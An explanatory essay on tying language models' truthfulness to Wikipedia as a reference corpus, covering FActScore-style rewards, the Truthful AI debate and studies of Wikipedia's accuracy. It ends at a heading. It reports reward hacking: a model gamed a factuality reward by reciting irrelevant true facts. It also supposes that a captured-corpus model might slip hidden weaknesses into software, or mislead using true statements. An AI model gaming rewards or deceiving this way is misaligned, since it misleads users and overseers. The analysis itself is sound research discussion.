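# Training AI models to be truthful by a trusted corpus, and what then depends on its editors

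## How a model's truthfulness is tied to a corpus

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to write by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. That training favours likely sentences, many of which are false. One remedy, *corpus anchoring*, is to make the model's factual statements match a body of text that people already trust, called a *reference corpus*. Developers can train the model on the corpus, supply the model with it or grade the model against it. The usual choice is Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs. How far anyone can rely on the anchored model then depends on the people who write, check, copy and own the text.

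A chatbot that relies on a corpus can repeat the corpus's errors. The Wikipedia article on Sajid Nadiadwala, an Indian film producer who directed his first film, *Kick*, in 2014, once said that "Kick brought him various debutant director awards." He had won only one, which a table in the same article listed correctly, and the news article cited for the sentence did not support it. When researchers asked PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, for a biography of Nadiadwala, it repeated the claim about "various debutant director awards." In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) sorted 30 of the chatbot's apparent errors by cause, and this was the only one they attributed to a mistake in Wikipedia. Copying its sources more faithfully would have prevented most of the chatbot's other mistakes, but it would not have prevented this one, because the source itself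 was wrong.

### Honesty, truthfulness and agreement with a corpus

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties that everyday talk runs together:

- A system is *truthful* if, whenever it states something, that thing is true.
- A system is *honest* if, whenever it states something, it believes it.
- A system is *undeluded* if, whenever it believes something, that thing is true.

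An honest system with no false beliefs is truthful. The strict versions of these properties are ideals, and in practice Evans and colleagues count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. They prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, partly because there is no settled way to establish what a model believes. They also worry that if training rewards stating a falsehood and also demands honesty, the model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

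Corpus anchoring has a different aim, which is that the corpus supports whatever the model states. This makes the model truthful only if everything the corpus supports is true, and the Nadiadwala sentence is supported but false. It makes the model honest only if the model believes whatever the corpus supports. Suppose a model has learned from a dozen film-news reports that there was a single award, and by any reasonable test believes this, but has been trained to repeat the encyclopedia's version. Its statement matches the corpus but is neither truthful nor honest. If the model instead believed the encyclopedia's sentence, repeating it would be honest but still not truthful.

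Because perfection is too much to demand, Evans and colleagues propose that models avoid *negligent* falsehoods, which are statements unacceptably likely to be false when a system of the day could feasibly have recognised that likelihood. A model could repeat many errors from a good encyclopedia without violating this standard. The Nadiadwala error is harder to judge because the evidence against it was in the same article. Evans and colleagues list filtering training text and retrieving from trusted sources among the ways to make models more truthful, but they warn that political interests might capture whatever body judges truth.

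### Four ways of anchoring

The loosest way to tie a model to a trusted corpus is to give that corpus extra weight in training, by showing it to the model more often than other sources. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of today's ChatGPT models, the model went through English Wikipedia about 3.4 times during training but covered less than half of a far larger scrape of the web. A given Wikipedia sentence therefore came up nearly eight times as often as a given sentence from the scrape. Leading developers now seldom publish such figures. Repetition makes the model more likely to give the encyclopedia's version of a fact, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

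Reinforcement learning is a more direct method. After the initial training, the model writes answers, and developers score them and adjust the model toward the answers that scored well. If the score counts facts that the corpus supports, the model becomes more likely to state such facts.

*Retrieval* adds text to a model's prompt without changing the model itself. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the chatbot searches the web, copies passages into the prompt beside the user's question, and builds a reply from them. A correction or a new mistake in the corpus can affect the very next answer.

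Benchmarks tie a model to a corpus indirectly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a key or standard for marking the answers, and developers tend to keep the versions of a model that do well on it. If the key comes from Wikipedia, a model loses marks for correct answers that disagree with Wikipedia. Developers can also easily use benchmark scores as a training signal. FactTune-FS, an earlier method, samples several answers to one question, scores them with the FActScore benchmark, and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer when two scores are far apart.

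### The supported-share score

FActScore is the historical origin of the score that many of these methods now use. Min and colleagues began from the observation that a sentence is too big a unit to mark. ChatGPT's sentences at the time held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. So they broke each answer into *atomic facts*, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and checked every atomic fact against a chosen corpus. The score of an answer is then simply

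*supported share = atomic facts that the corpus supports ÷ all atomic facts in the answer*

and the score of a model is the average over the questions it agrees to answer. Refusals drop out.

In an invented example, a model answers, "Sajid Nadiadwala is an Indian film producer. He directed *Kick* (2014), which brought him several awards for a debut director." This answer splits into five atomic facts. Whether the last one counts as supported depends on which part of the old Wikipedia article the checker reads.

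| Atomic fact | True? | Supported, if the checker reads the false sentence | Supported, if the checker reads the awards table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadiadwala is Indian | yes | yes | yes |
| He is a film producer | yes | yes | yes |
| He directed *Kick* | yes | yes | yes |
| *Kick* came out in 2014 | yes | yes | yes |
| *Kick* brought him several debut awards | no | yes | no |
| **Share** | **4/5** | **5/5** | **4/5** |

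Correcting the last fact to "one debut award" makes every statement in the answer true, but a checker given only the article's false sentence lowers its score to 4/5. The human annotators in the 2023 study had the whole article and labelled the chatbot's claim unsupported. An automatic checker working from a few retrieved passages might never be given the table.

Min and colleagues say openly that they score whether a given source supports a fact, not whether the fact is "globally true", because they think users should choose the source they trust. They also assume that nobody could dispute whether the corpus supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the corpus does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. The Nadiadwala article violates the third. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the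 assumptions hold reasonably well there. That is fair, but it means the method was first tested under favourable conditions.

Omissions from the corpus cause a different problem. Seven of the 30 errors in the PerplexityAI sample were claims that annotators rejected after reading the whole page, often because Wikipedia did not mention something it would be expected to mention. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. That claim may well be true, but this score penalizes a true fact missing from Wikipedia as much as a fabrication.

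In the 2023 tests, on biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are long obsolete, but the automatic version of the test lasted. It estimated a model's score to within two percentage points of the human result and made it practical to compute scores thousands of times.

### From score to reward

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) includes the supported share in a training reward, with Wikipedia as the corpus. It splits the model's written reasoning, but not its final answer, into atomic facts. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checks each fact against passages from the English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2023. The share of facts supported, between 0 and 1, is added to a formatting reward of +1 if correct or −1 if incorrect, and to a final-answer reward of +2 if right, +1 for declining to answer, or −1 if wrong. Training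 then compares several attempts at the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If two attempts differed only in how many debut awards they gave Nadiadwala, and the checker had retrieved the false sentence from Wikipedia, the update would favour the attempt with the false number.

*KnowRL* is good evidence that a developer can build Wikipedia into a reward, but weak evidence that doing so makes a model know more. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, a small model's wrong answers fell from 78.00% to 57.67%, while refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. The model gave five right answers both before and after training, so it had learned to decline more questions, not to answer more of them correctly. Most of that change did not come from the Wikipedia check. When Ren and colleagues rewarded only format and supported facts, 80.67% of answers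 were wrong, compared with 74.00% when they rewarded format alone. Adding the Wikipedia check to the other two rewards reduced wrong answers from 60.67% to 57.67%, a difference of nine questions, and made results worse on a Chinese test.

The supported share also has a flaw that has nothing to do with the quality of the corpus. One correct fact scores as well as fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, working mainly at Meta, found that a model rewarded for factual precision alone learned to write much shorter answers. When they also rewarded detail, it found another way out: asked who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney and went on to recite a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Their eventual reward was

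*F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B*

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer, *F* the number supported, and *B* is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and of relevance. With it, the rate of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average across six tests, and answers held 23% more facts. The checker here used Google Search, so the reference corpus was whatever the search engine returned, with no single body of editors behind it.

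Researchers continue to propose variants. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward for each sentence of reasoning that follows from evidence in a source such as Wikipedia. The reward in *FARCA* (2026) weights each atomic fact by a reliability estimate before averaging. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two others. The first uses a reward that combines the share of claims that are supported, the number of supported claims, and a judging model's rating of relevance, much like the reward of Chen and colleagues. The second uses an all-or-nothing reward, which an answer loses if any part of it contradicts the retrieved documents. Under this second reward, a model should be penalized less for stating true facts that the corpus lacks, but it is penalized more for correctly contradicting the corpus.

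### How Wikipedia decides what stands

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and edits usually appear at once, so any checking happens afterwards. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to find each claim in a reliable published source. An editor's own knowledge does not count, however good it is. Editors decide among themselves which sources are reliable. In 2017, for example, they judged the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, generally unreliable.

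Until 2012 the policy's opening gave the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". That phrase is no longer in the opening, but an editor who is sure that the published sources are wrong must still wait for a better source. Editors concede in one essay that a Wikipedia of the sixth century BC would have reported a flat Earth as fact. An anchored model therefore inherits the errors of newspapers and textbooks even when editors follow the policy. It also inherits errors that break the policy, such as the Nadiadwala sentence, whose citation did not support it.

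Volunteers watch articles and recent changes, and when they find a bad edit they make a *reversion*, which restores the earlier text. Much of this work concerns *vandalism*, edits made deliberately to damage an article. Automated programs, or bots, catch the obvious cases. ClueBot NG, the best known on the English Wikipedia, scores new edits and reverts those that look like vandalism. If bad edits continue, administrators can protect a page, which limits who may edit it.

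InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google's search results showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as dead after someone changed his Wikipedia article to say he had been killed. The false claim appeared at 9:47 GMT and was corrected at 10:29, but vandals went on adding other false details. The page had 22 edits that day, compared with five in the previous month. Volunteers reverted the malicious edits within 1 to 43 minutes, and administrators then restricted editing to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits. The Wikimedia Foundation took the episode as a sign that the volunteer model works.

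Google's panel used a live Wikipedia page, but many other users of Wikipedia work from a *snapshot*, or dump, which is a copy of the corpus at one moment. Wikimedia publishes snapshots at regular intervals so that others can reuse the text. A snapshot contains whatever was in the articles when it was made, including an edit that a volunteer reverted a minute later, and it is not updated with later corrections. The snapshot used in *KnowRL* was about nineteen months old when the paper came out.

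### How AI companies use it

Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm for large-scale users, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers in January 2026, alongside Google. It sells them the latest version of any article on request, downloadable snapshots in every language, refreshed hourly, and a live stream of changes. It also calls Wikipedia one of the highest-quality datasets for training language models. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but few developers would disagree. *The New York Times* reported in July 2026 that AI systems "hoover up" Wikipedia's content to inform Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, as quoted in Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026).

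The foundation treats training and retrieval as different uses. In October 2026, it asked a New York court to accept a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. In the brief, the foundation argued that training on copied text was probably lawful without permission, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. According to Rijo, it wants chatbots that retrieve its articles to give credit and keep the text under the same open licence. Credit would at least let a reader trace a sentence back to the article and its edit history. Training does not preserve that link, and nothing in the January announcement shows how heavily any of the customers weights Wikipedia when training a model.

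## What a model inherits from its corpus, in theory

Anchoring replaces some of a model's own mistakes with the corpus's mistakes. Suppose a model copies the corpus on a share *a* of its claims. The corpus is wrong about a fraction *e* of those, and the model, left to itself, is wrong about a fraction *d* of the rest. Then

*error rate = a·e + (1 − a)·d*

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model is wrong 15% of the time on its own and the corpus is wrong 3% of the time. If the model makes 10,000 claims and copies 9,000 of them from the corpus, it repeats 270 of the corpus's errors and adds 150 of its own, for a total of 420, or 4.2%.

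| Share of claims copied (*a*) | Error rate | Part of the errors that comes from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | none |
| 25% | 12% | 6% |
| 50% | 9% | 17% |
| 75% | 6% | 38% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 64% |
| 100% | 3% | all |

Each extra ten points of copying lowers the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, even if the model becomes no more capable, which is a good argument for anchoring. But as copying increases, a larger share of the remaining errors comes from the editors, and a developer can do less to reduce those errors by improving the model.

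The illustration makes two assumptions that favor anchoring. The first is that the model copies perfectly. If it garbled 5% of the true claims it copied, about 8% of its copied claims would be wrong instead of 3%. The second is that the model would otherwise have been wrong on 15% of the claims it copies, which is doubtful because encyclopedias tend to be best on well-known subjects, and models tend to know those best too. Suppose the model's own error rate is 4% on the half of its claims that the corpus covers and 26% on the other half, which still averages 15%. Copying the covered half then lowers the overall rate only to 14.5%, not to 9%. If the model's own error rate on the covered half fell to 2%, copying a corpus with a 3% error rate would make it less accurate.

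Whether a corpus is worth copying depends on how accurate it is compared with the model on the same claims, so a corpus that was well worth copying for one generation of models may not be for the next.

### Grading with the same corpus

A developer can't make that comparison by grading the model against the corpus. On questions that the corpus covers completely, a model that copied it perfectly would be wrong 3% of the time, but its measured error would be zero. A model that was never wrong would contradict the corpus on that 3%, so it would score 97% and rank second. If the developer used the same score as a training reward, the reward would favour a false answer over a true one on those questions.

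Evans and colleagues discuss a more general version of this problem. Evaluators who know less than the AI must either penalise it for claims they can't confirm or take its word. Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Grading a model by the share of its claims that the encyclopedia supports always penalises the claims that can't be confirmed. This does little harm while models know less than the encyclopedia, but more as they overtake it.

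One critic of *Truthful AI* proposed calling what such standards measure *credibility*, meaning that a system rarely says anything its evaluators judge to be plainly untrue. Training a system to meet the standard makes it credible, but makes it truthful only where the evaluators are right. The critic also doubted that removing false statements would remove much deception. A model with a reason to mislead could do so with true statements, just as a strong chess program forbidden to give checkmate with its queen would still beat almost everyone.

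A corpus can pass on that kind of fault without anyone intending it. An article on a politician might describe every scandal and none of the acquittals, yet contain only accurate sentences. If a model summarises the article faithfully, every atomic fact in the summary will be marked correct, and *e* will not reflect the slant.

### When several models agree

People often check a surprising claim by asking someone else, and they can do the same with AI models by putting the question to two chatbots. Suppose each chatbot is wrong 3% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same question 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time, or about one question in 1,100. If both copy the same corpus, they make the same mistakes, so both are wrong 3% of the time, and asking more chatbots that copy it adds no further check.

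Real systems would fall somewhere between these cases, but even partial sharing removes most of the benefit of checking one model against another. Suppose two of each model's three percentage points of error come from the shared corpus and one is its own. The models are then wrong together about 2.01% of the time, because checking catches almost all of the private errors but none of the shared ones.

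The same reasoning applies to the people or models that grade answers. Evans and colleagues point out that evaluators' biases cancel out only if they are independent. AI graders that all retrieve from Wikipedia are not independent, even if different companies built them.

Using different encyclopedias helps less than it might seem, because they can share sources. *Grokipedia* (Trinity College Dublin, 2025), Taha Yasseri's article about the AI-generated encyclopedia Elon Musk launched as a rival to Wikipedia, notes that Wikipedia inherits the biases of the media, universities and other institutions behind its published sources. Two encyclopedias that rely on the same newspapers will share the newspapers' mistakes even if their editors work independently. Their agreement is strong evidence only if the claims have separate origins, such as a court record and an interview with the defendant.

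### Errors that somebody chose

So far *e* has been an average, which summarizes honest mistakes reasonably well but is a poor measure of falsehoods that someone has chosen for their effect. In a hypothetical corpus of ten million claims, 3% of them false, twenty more false claims would raise the error rate to 3.0002%. An auditor who checked 1,000 claims at random would have about a 0.2% chance of finding any of the twenty. Yet one false claim about the safe dose of a common medicine, or about a criminal conviction that a candidate never had, could do more harm than thousands of wrong release dates.

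The harm from a false claim depends on how many people hear it, how many believe it and what they then do. Honest errors are scattered across subjects, most of which few people ask about, but someone who wants to deceive can choose both the timing and a subject that many people ask about. The false report of Sam Altman's death in August 2026 was one of many millions of claims on Wikipedia, and it reached Google's search results within the hour.

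Evans and colleagues recognise that a system with excellent average truthfulness could still tell one lie when the stakes were high. One of them later posted a draft scoring scheme that had been left out of the paper. Under a simple average, one entirely false statement counts as much as four statements that are each 75% true. The draft raised the degree of falsity to the fourth power, so the false statement would count 64 times as much as the other four combined. The power of four was only a best guess. The scheme sensibly gives blatant falsehoods a heavy penalty, but it still treats a false dose and a false release date alike. Covering the worst case would mean deciding in advance which subjects matter most and checking those much more closely than the rest.

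### Who judges what is true

*Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, mainly proposes standards that outside institutions can enforce. Certification bodies would test whether a system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. The minimum standard, avoiding negligent falsehoods, could rise as the technology improved. Retrieval from trusted sources would help developers meet it, but Evans and colleagues observe that the difficulty then becomes building sources that deserve the trust.

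Evans and colleagues worry that bodies set up to judge whether AI is truthful could go wrong in two ways. In *editorial capture*, a political group takes control of the judge and uses it for propaganda or censorship. In *ossification*, nobody intends harm, but an official method of deciding what is true becomes rigid and crowds out the varied, self-correcting ways in which people discover their mistakes. Evans and colleagues themselves raise the comparison with Orwell's Ministry of Truth. A reader of the paper said that the same institutions in the sixteenth century would have produced an AI that recommended leeches for a fever.

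Having several judging bodies protects against ossification, but makes it more likely that some group will capture at least one of them. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest decentralised bodies, perhaps modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These might be harder to capture because they rely on many people who live far apart and are hard to identify.

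That is a fair argument about bribery and threats, since anonymous editors are hard to find. It is weaker against infiltration, because anonymity also makes it hard to tell whether forty accounts belong to forty people or to one organization.

Anchoring also requires more of Wikipedia than this proposal does. Evans and colleagues favour rules that prevent egregious untruths without forcing AI systems to conform. A supported-share reward penalises the model for every disagreement with Wikipedia, large or small, so the model can learn a mild slant that no adjudicator would call egregious.

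### The objections and the replies

The passage on decentralised bodies drew the sharpest criticism when the paper appeared online. One commenter found it too optimistic, because many people complain of left-wing bias in Wikipedia and in academia, which is also a decentralised system for judging truth. The commenter argued that the other two models work because their mistakes are exposed fairly quickly, when software crashes or a bet loses. There is no such test for a question like what causes unequal outcomes between social groups, and the commenter thought we know very little about how to protect any body that judges such questions, decentralised or not, from political capture.

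One author largely accepted this. The author still thought the passage literally true, but admitted that its two uses of "might" were "doing a lot of work", and added that some academic disciplines do seem to track the truth on complex topics despite complaints of bias.

A second reply defended the proposal by arguing that capture is a matter of degree, so one can ask what percentage of a judge's answers are false because of bias. Most questions people ask an AI, such as how to fix a program or whether a particular doctor has the right expertise, or questions about chemistry, have little to do with politics, and a biased judge could still answer nearly all of them accurately. A user who suspected bias could also ask the AI whether a subject was controversial and what the best opposing argument was, though the reply conceded that some users would not ask and that the same bias might affect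 the answer.

This reply works well for average error rates. If 2% of questions were political and a captured corpus had wrong answers to half of them, the overall error rate would rise by only one percentage point. The reply does not address deliberate falsehoods, because whoever captures a corpus will care about exactly those political questions.

The first commenter then asked what an AI trained by a biased judge would be *trying* to do. It might be trying to advance the judge's politics, and so could selectively manipulate answers on subjects far from politics, or even insert hidden weaknesses into software. Or it might be trying to tell the truth from very strange starting assumptions, with unpredictable results later.

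It seems more likely that an anchored model would simply learn to predict what the corpus says. Such a model would behave exactly like one that aims at truth wherever the corpus is right, so both would earn the same reward there, but it would earn more where the corpus is wrong. It need not have any political agenda, but it would follow any change the editors made to the corpus, and it would have no reason to object if they were captured.

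Other readers doubted that a neutral judge could be found. One thought that groups with an agenda had already captured almost every important judging body to some degree, and that Wikipedia was an admirable exception, though even it had been captured more than people realised. On this view, the reason to have many bodies is that one of them might stay free, which is the reverse of the paper's reason. Another reader feared that competing judges would split the internet into camps, each with its own approved AI. One of the paper's authors replied that people could choose whether to adopt a standard and whose, and that standards could differ by use, with stricter ones for assessing the safety of nuclear weapons than for teaching children a language. Such choice suits anchoring in technical fields, but in politics it lets people pick a corpus that matches what they already believe.

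According to the "Ministries of Truth" objection, AI systems left alone will say so many false things that only fools will rely on them. But if prestigious institutions certify them as truthful, and "truthful" in practice means following the party line, people will believe them and the remaining falsehoods will do more damage.

*AMA on Truthful AI* (Cotton-Barratt and Evans, 2021), a question session held two weeks after the paper came out, covered this concern. Evans doubted that people would learn to distrust AI on their own. He argued that developers will make systems accurate on uncontroversial topics anyway, because systems that constantly produce wild falsehoods aren't useful, and that human charlatans keep devoted followers despite their record. He also expected some form of regulation regardless of the paper. A co-author agreed that the danger was real but was sceptical of leaving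 a problem unsolved for fear that people would grow complacent, and placed the burden of proof on those who would not fix it. The questioner found the replies very helpful and basically endorsed the project.

Another set of invented numbers illustrates the objection. Suppose readers believe 25% of what an unanchored model tells them, and 15% of its statements are false. For every 100 statements, they pick up 3.75 false beliefs. An anchored model is wrong only 4.2% of the time, but readers believe 95% of what it tells them, so they pick up 3.99 false beliefs, slightly more than before, even though the model makes less than a third as many errors. They also pick up about 91 true beliefs instead of 21. Most people would consider that a very good trade, but it no longer is one if someone who has captured the corpus selected the false beliefs.

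### Trusting Wikipedia as testimony

Philosophers were asking whether to believe Wikipedia long before developers built it into training rewards. Much of what anyone knows rests on *testimony*, the word of other people. We normally judge testimony partly by who gives it, but it is not obvious who is giving it in a Wikipedia article. Deborah Tollefsen asked in "Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony" (2009) whether an article is a collection of statements by individual editors or a statement by the community as a whole.

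In "Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia" (2008), Don Fallis concentrated on whether people end up knowing more because they use Wikipedia. He thought it fairly reliable and argued for comparing it with the sources people would otherwise consult, which are often other free websites rather than a scholarly encyclopedia. *Truthful AI* gave much the same answer to a commenter who listed fact-checkers' failures, saying that their whole record should be considered and compared with the alternatives.

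Fallis also held that reliability is only one virtue of a source. It also matters how many people can learn from it, how much they can learn, and how quickly. Some forms of anchoring look less impressive by these other standards. For instance, the small model in the *KnowRL* experiment became more reliable but no more informative.

P. D. Magnus was more cautious. In "On Trusting Wikipedia" (2009) he argued that articles vary too much for any single verdict, so readers have to work out where to trust it. He described five ways in which people ordinarily do this with a source, and argued that Wikipedia frustrates all of them to some degree:

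- *Authority.* Readers consider who is speaking, but an article has no single named author who answers for it.
- *Plausibility of style.* Cranks often write like cranks, but on Wikipedia a volunteer who knows nothing of the subject may tidy the prose.
- *Plausibility of content.* Editors remove absurd claims first, so the falsehoods that remain tend to be believable.
- *Calibration.* Readers test a source on what they already know, but different people wrote the next article, or even the next paragraph.
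- *Sampling.* Readers look for the claim elsewhere, but many other websites copy Wikipedia.

An anchored chatbot makes most of these harder still. It writes in the same fluent style whether the underlying article had 500 careful editors or one careless one. Someone who finds it accurate about chemistry has learned little about its accuracy on minor politicians, because different volunteers wrote those articles. Its answers also leave out warning signs that a doubtful reader could find on Wikipedia, such as a sentence added yesterday or an ongoing dispute among a page's editors.

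## How often Wikipedia is wrong: expert reviews and cross-checks

The 3% share of false claims used in earlier examples was invented, and there is no settled figure for Wikipedia. Researchers have mostly tried to measure it by asking experts to review a sample of articles or by searching for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. Experts can judge whether a statement is true, but they work slowly, so their samples are small, and the best-known reviews are more than ten years old. Software can check statements from anywhere in the encyclopedia, but a contradiction shows only that at least one of the statements is false, not which one.

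### Nature's comparison with Britannica

In December 2005 the journal Nature published the most famous comparison of Wikipedia with Encyclopædia Britannica. Its news staff chose a range of science topics, took the entries on each from the two encyclopedias' websites, and sent each pair to an expert on the subject without saying which was which. The staff sent out 50 pairs and got back 42 usable reviews. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and the staff counted the problems they reported.

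Reviewers found 162 inaccuracies in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica in total. Only eight were serious, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept, with four in each encyclopedia. The worst pair of articles was on Dmitry Mendeleev, co-creator of the periodic table, where the historian Michael Gordin found 19 errors in Wikipedia and eight in Britannica. Some were trivial, such as his birth order. According to Gordin, Mendeleev was the 13th child, but Wikipedia listed him as the 14th and Britannica as the 17th.

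*Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005), a report in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, collected several other methods of scoring the same reviews, and these methods produce different winners.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors in total | 4 | 4 |
| Topics on which it had fewer inaccuracies (10 were draws) | 10 | 22 |
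| Articles with no inaccuracies | 4 | 2 |

Chance could also explain part of the gap. If the two encyclopedias were equally accurate, a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 10 would come up about one time in twenty.

Three months later, Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded a full retraction. Some of its complaints were about the text that reviewers had received. The reviewer on lipids saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article, and so reported omissions that the rest of the article covered. The text on Dolly the sheep came from a yearbook, and the text on ethanol from an encyclopedia for younger readers. Nature's staff had made the text on the aldol reaction, a topic in organic chemistry, by joining passages from two articles with a clause they wrote themselves.

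Britannica also complained that nobody had checked the reviewers. One of them corrected the name of an Italian town from "Crotone" to "Crotona", and Nature counted an error, although Crotone is the preferred spelling. Other "errors" were matters of editorial taste. A reviewer wanted the article on the Haber-Bosch process to include the chemical equation, which Britannica's editors had left out because they thought words were enough for general readers.

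Nature (2006) refused to retract. It had set out to compare two websites, and Britannica's search page returned the yearbook and student articles. In a few cases it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias to keep the lengths similar. It agreed that it had not checked its reviewers' claims, but argued that reviewers who didn't know which text was which would have made the same mistakes about both. It also noted that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 points. In a longer reply, Nature accepted that its spliced text on the aldol reaction may have confused the reviewer, but said two of the four inaccuracies in it were plain errors of fact.

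Nature's defence of the comparison is fairly good, although The Signpost reported that several people thought a reader could have guessed the source from the content. The defence is much weaker for the totals, which a developer choosing a reference corpus needs as well as the ranking. If half the reviewers' complaints about each encyclopedia were mistaken, the averages would fall to about 1.9 inaccuracies per article for Wikipedia and 1.5 for Britannica. Wikipedia would still have a third more inaccuracies than Britannica, but both would have half as many as Nature reported.

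The number of errors found may have depended on the reviewer. The blog post *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis* noted that topics with many errors in one encyclopedia tended to have many in the other, with a correlation of 0.574. This could be because some experts were pickier, or because some topics are harder to write about.

### Two medical reviews that disagree

Two reviews from 2014 reached opposite conclusions about Wikipedia's medical articles. In the favourable one, *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014) randomly chose 100 drugs from a list of 300 that medical students in Munich have to learn. For each drug, they collected the statements that two standard German textbooks both made about its uses, mechanism, side effects, contraindications and passage through the body, then looked for those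 statements in the German Wikipedia.

The paper reports that Wikipedia was 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. It defines accuracy as the number of correct statements in Wikipedia divided by the number of statements the two textbooks share. Taken literally, accuracy could not exceed 83.8%, because Wikipedia contained only that share of the statements. The 99.7% presumably means that Wikipedia was almost never wrong when it covered a point on which both textbooks agreed. A check of fifty drugs in the English Wikipedia against two English-language textbooks found similar accuracy and 93.1% completeness.

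Hasty and colleagues published the unfavourable review in an osteopathic medical journal. They picked ten Wikipedia articles, one for each of the ten most costly medical conditions in the United States. For each article, two reviewers listed the factual assertions and checked them against recent peer-reviewed literature. Hasty and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference between Wikipedia and the literature for nine of the ten articles. The news site eWeek ran the story under the headline *Wikipedia Articles on Medical Conditions Riddled With Errors*. That was stronger than the passage eWeek quoted, according to which the assertions were "inconsistent with peer-reviewed sources" and one could argue that this made them errors.

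The journal then printed four critical letters, all under the study's title. Fraser, in *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature for Information About the 10 Most Costly Medical Conditions* (2014), objected that some articles were a poor match for the conditions they represented, with lung cancer standing for all cancer and depression for all mental disorders. The reviewers had also chosen the papers to treat as the standard themselves. Leo and Lacasse (2014) doubted that third-year residents, doctors still in training, could settle complex questions outside their expertise by looking them up.

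The statistics were worse, because Hasty and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two sources marked on the same items, on data that didn't fit it. The study assumed the peer-reviewed literature was right instead of marking it, and the two reviewers of an article had generally not checked the same assertions. George Chen's letter (2014) showed that swapping two rows in the osteoarthritis data, which changes nothing about Wikipedia, moved the *p*-value from .003, a strong result, to .522, which is far from significant. The fourth letter reported that all but one of the study's *p*-values could be reproduced by entering the study's figures into the test incorrectly.

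Chen found from the raw counts that reviewers had matched 78.3% of assertions to the literature on average, with articles ranging from 65.9% to 91.0%. This average is much more useful than "nine out of ten articles", but it still seems irreconcilable with 99.7%.

Most of the gap probably comes from which source each study started with. Kräenbring and colleagues took claims from the textbooks and looked for them in Wikipedia, so they would never have tested a false Wikipedia claim that neither textbook mentioned. Hasty's reviewers took claims from Wikipedia and looked for them in the literature. They tested every kind of claim, but could fail to match a true one because they missed the right paper. Chen also pointed out that a match is probably genuine but a failure to match may not be. The 78.3% is in effect the share of claims for which reviewers found support, as in FActScore, but with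 medical journals as the reference instead of Wikipedia.

### Why the figures don't convert

Reports on Wikipedia's accuracy quote errors per article, the share of articles with an error, and the share of statements that are false as if they were interchangeable. Suppose every statement has the same chance *p* of being false, independently of the others, and an article contains *n* statements. Then

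*errors per article = n·p*

*share of articles with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* fixed at 1%, the other two measures depend entirely on length:

| Statements in the article | False statements | Errors per article | Articles with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 400 | 1% | 4 | 98% |

An encyclopedia with longer articles looks worse on both of the other measures even if each sentence is just as reliable. Nature tried to match article lengths for this reason, but the Wikipedia editors who tried to reconstruct its sample could not make all the lengths fit. Nature's count of 3.9 inaccuracies per article would mean that 3.9% of statements were false if each article held 100 statements, and about 1% if each held 400. But this conversion isn't really valid, because Nature also counted omissions, which are not false statements.

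Real errors also cluster. If the 162 inaccuracies Nature's reviewers found had been spread at random over 42 equally long articles, fewer than one article would be expected to have none, but four had none. The Mendeleev article had 12% of the total. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular article, which was Magnus's complaint about trusting Wikipedia as a whole.

These reviews describe the Wikipedia of 2005 and of 2012 to 2014. Thousands of editors have worked on it since, and developers now anchor models to a much larger version. The most ambitious recent attempt to measure its quality was designed to answer a different question.

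### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

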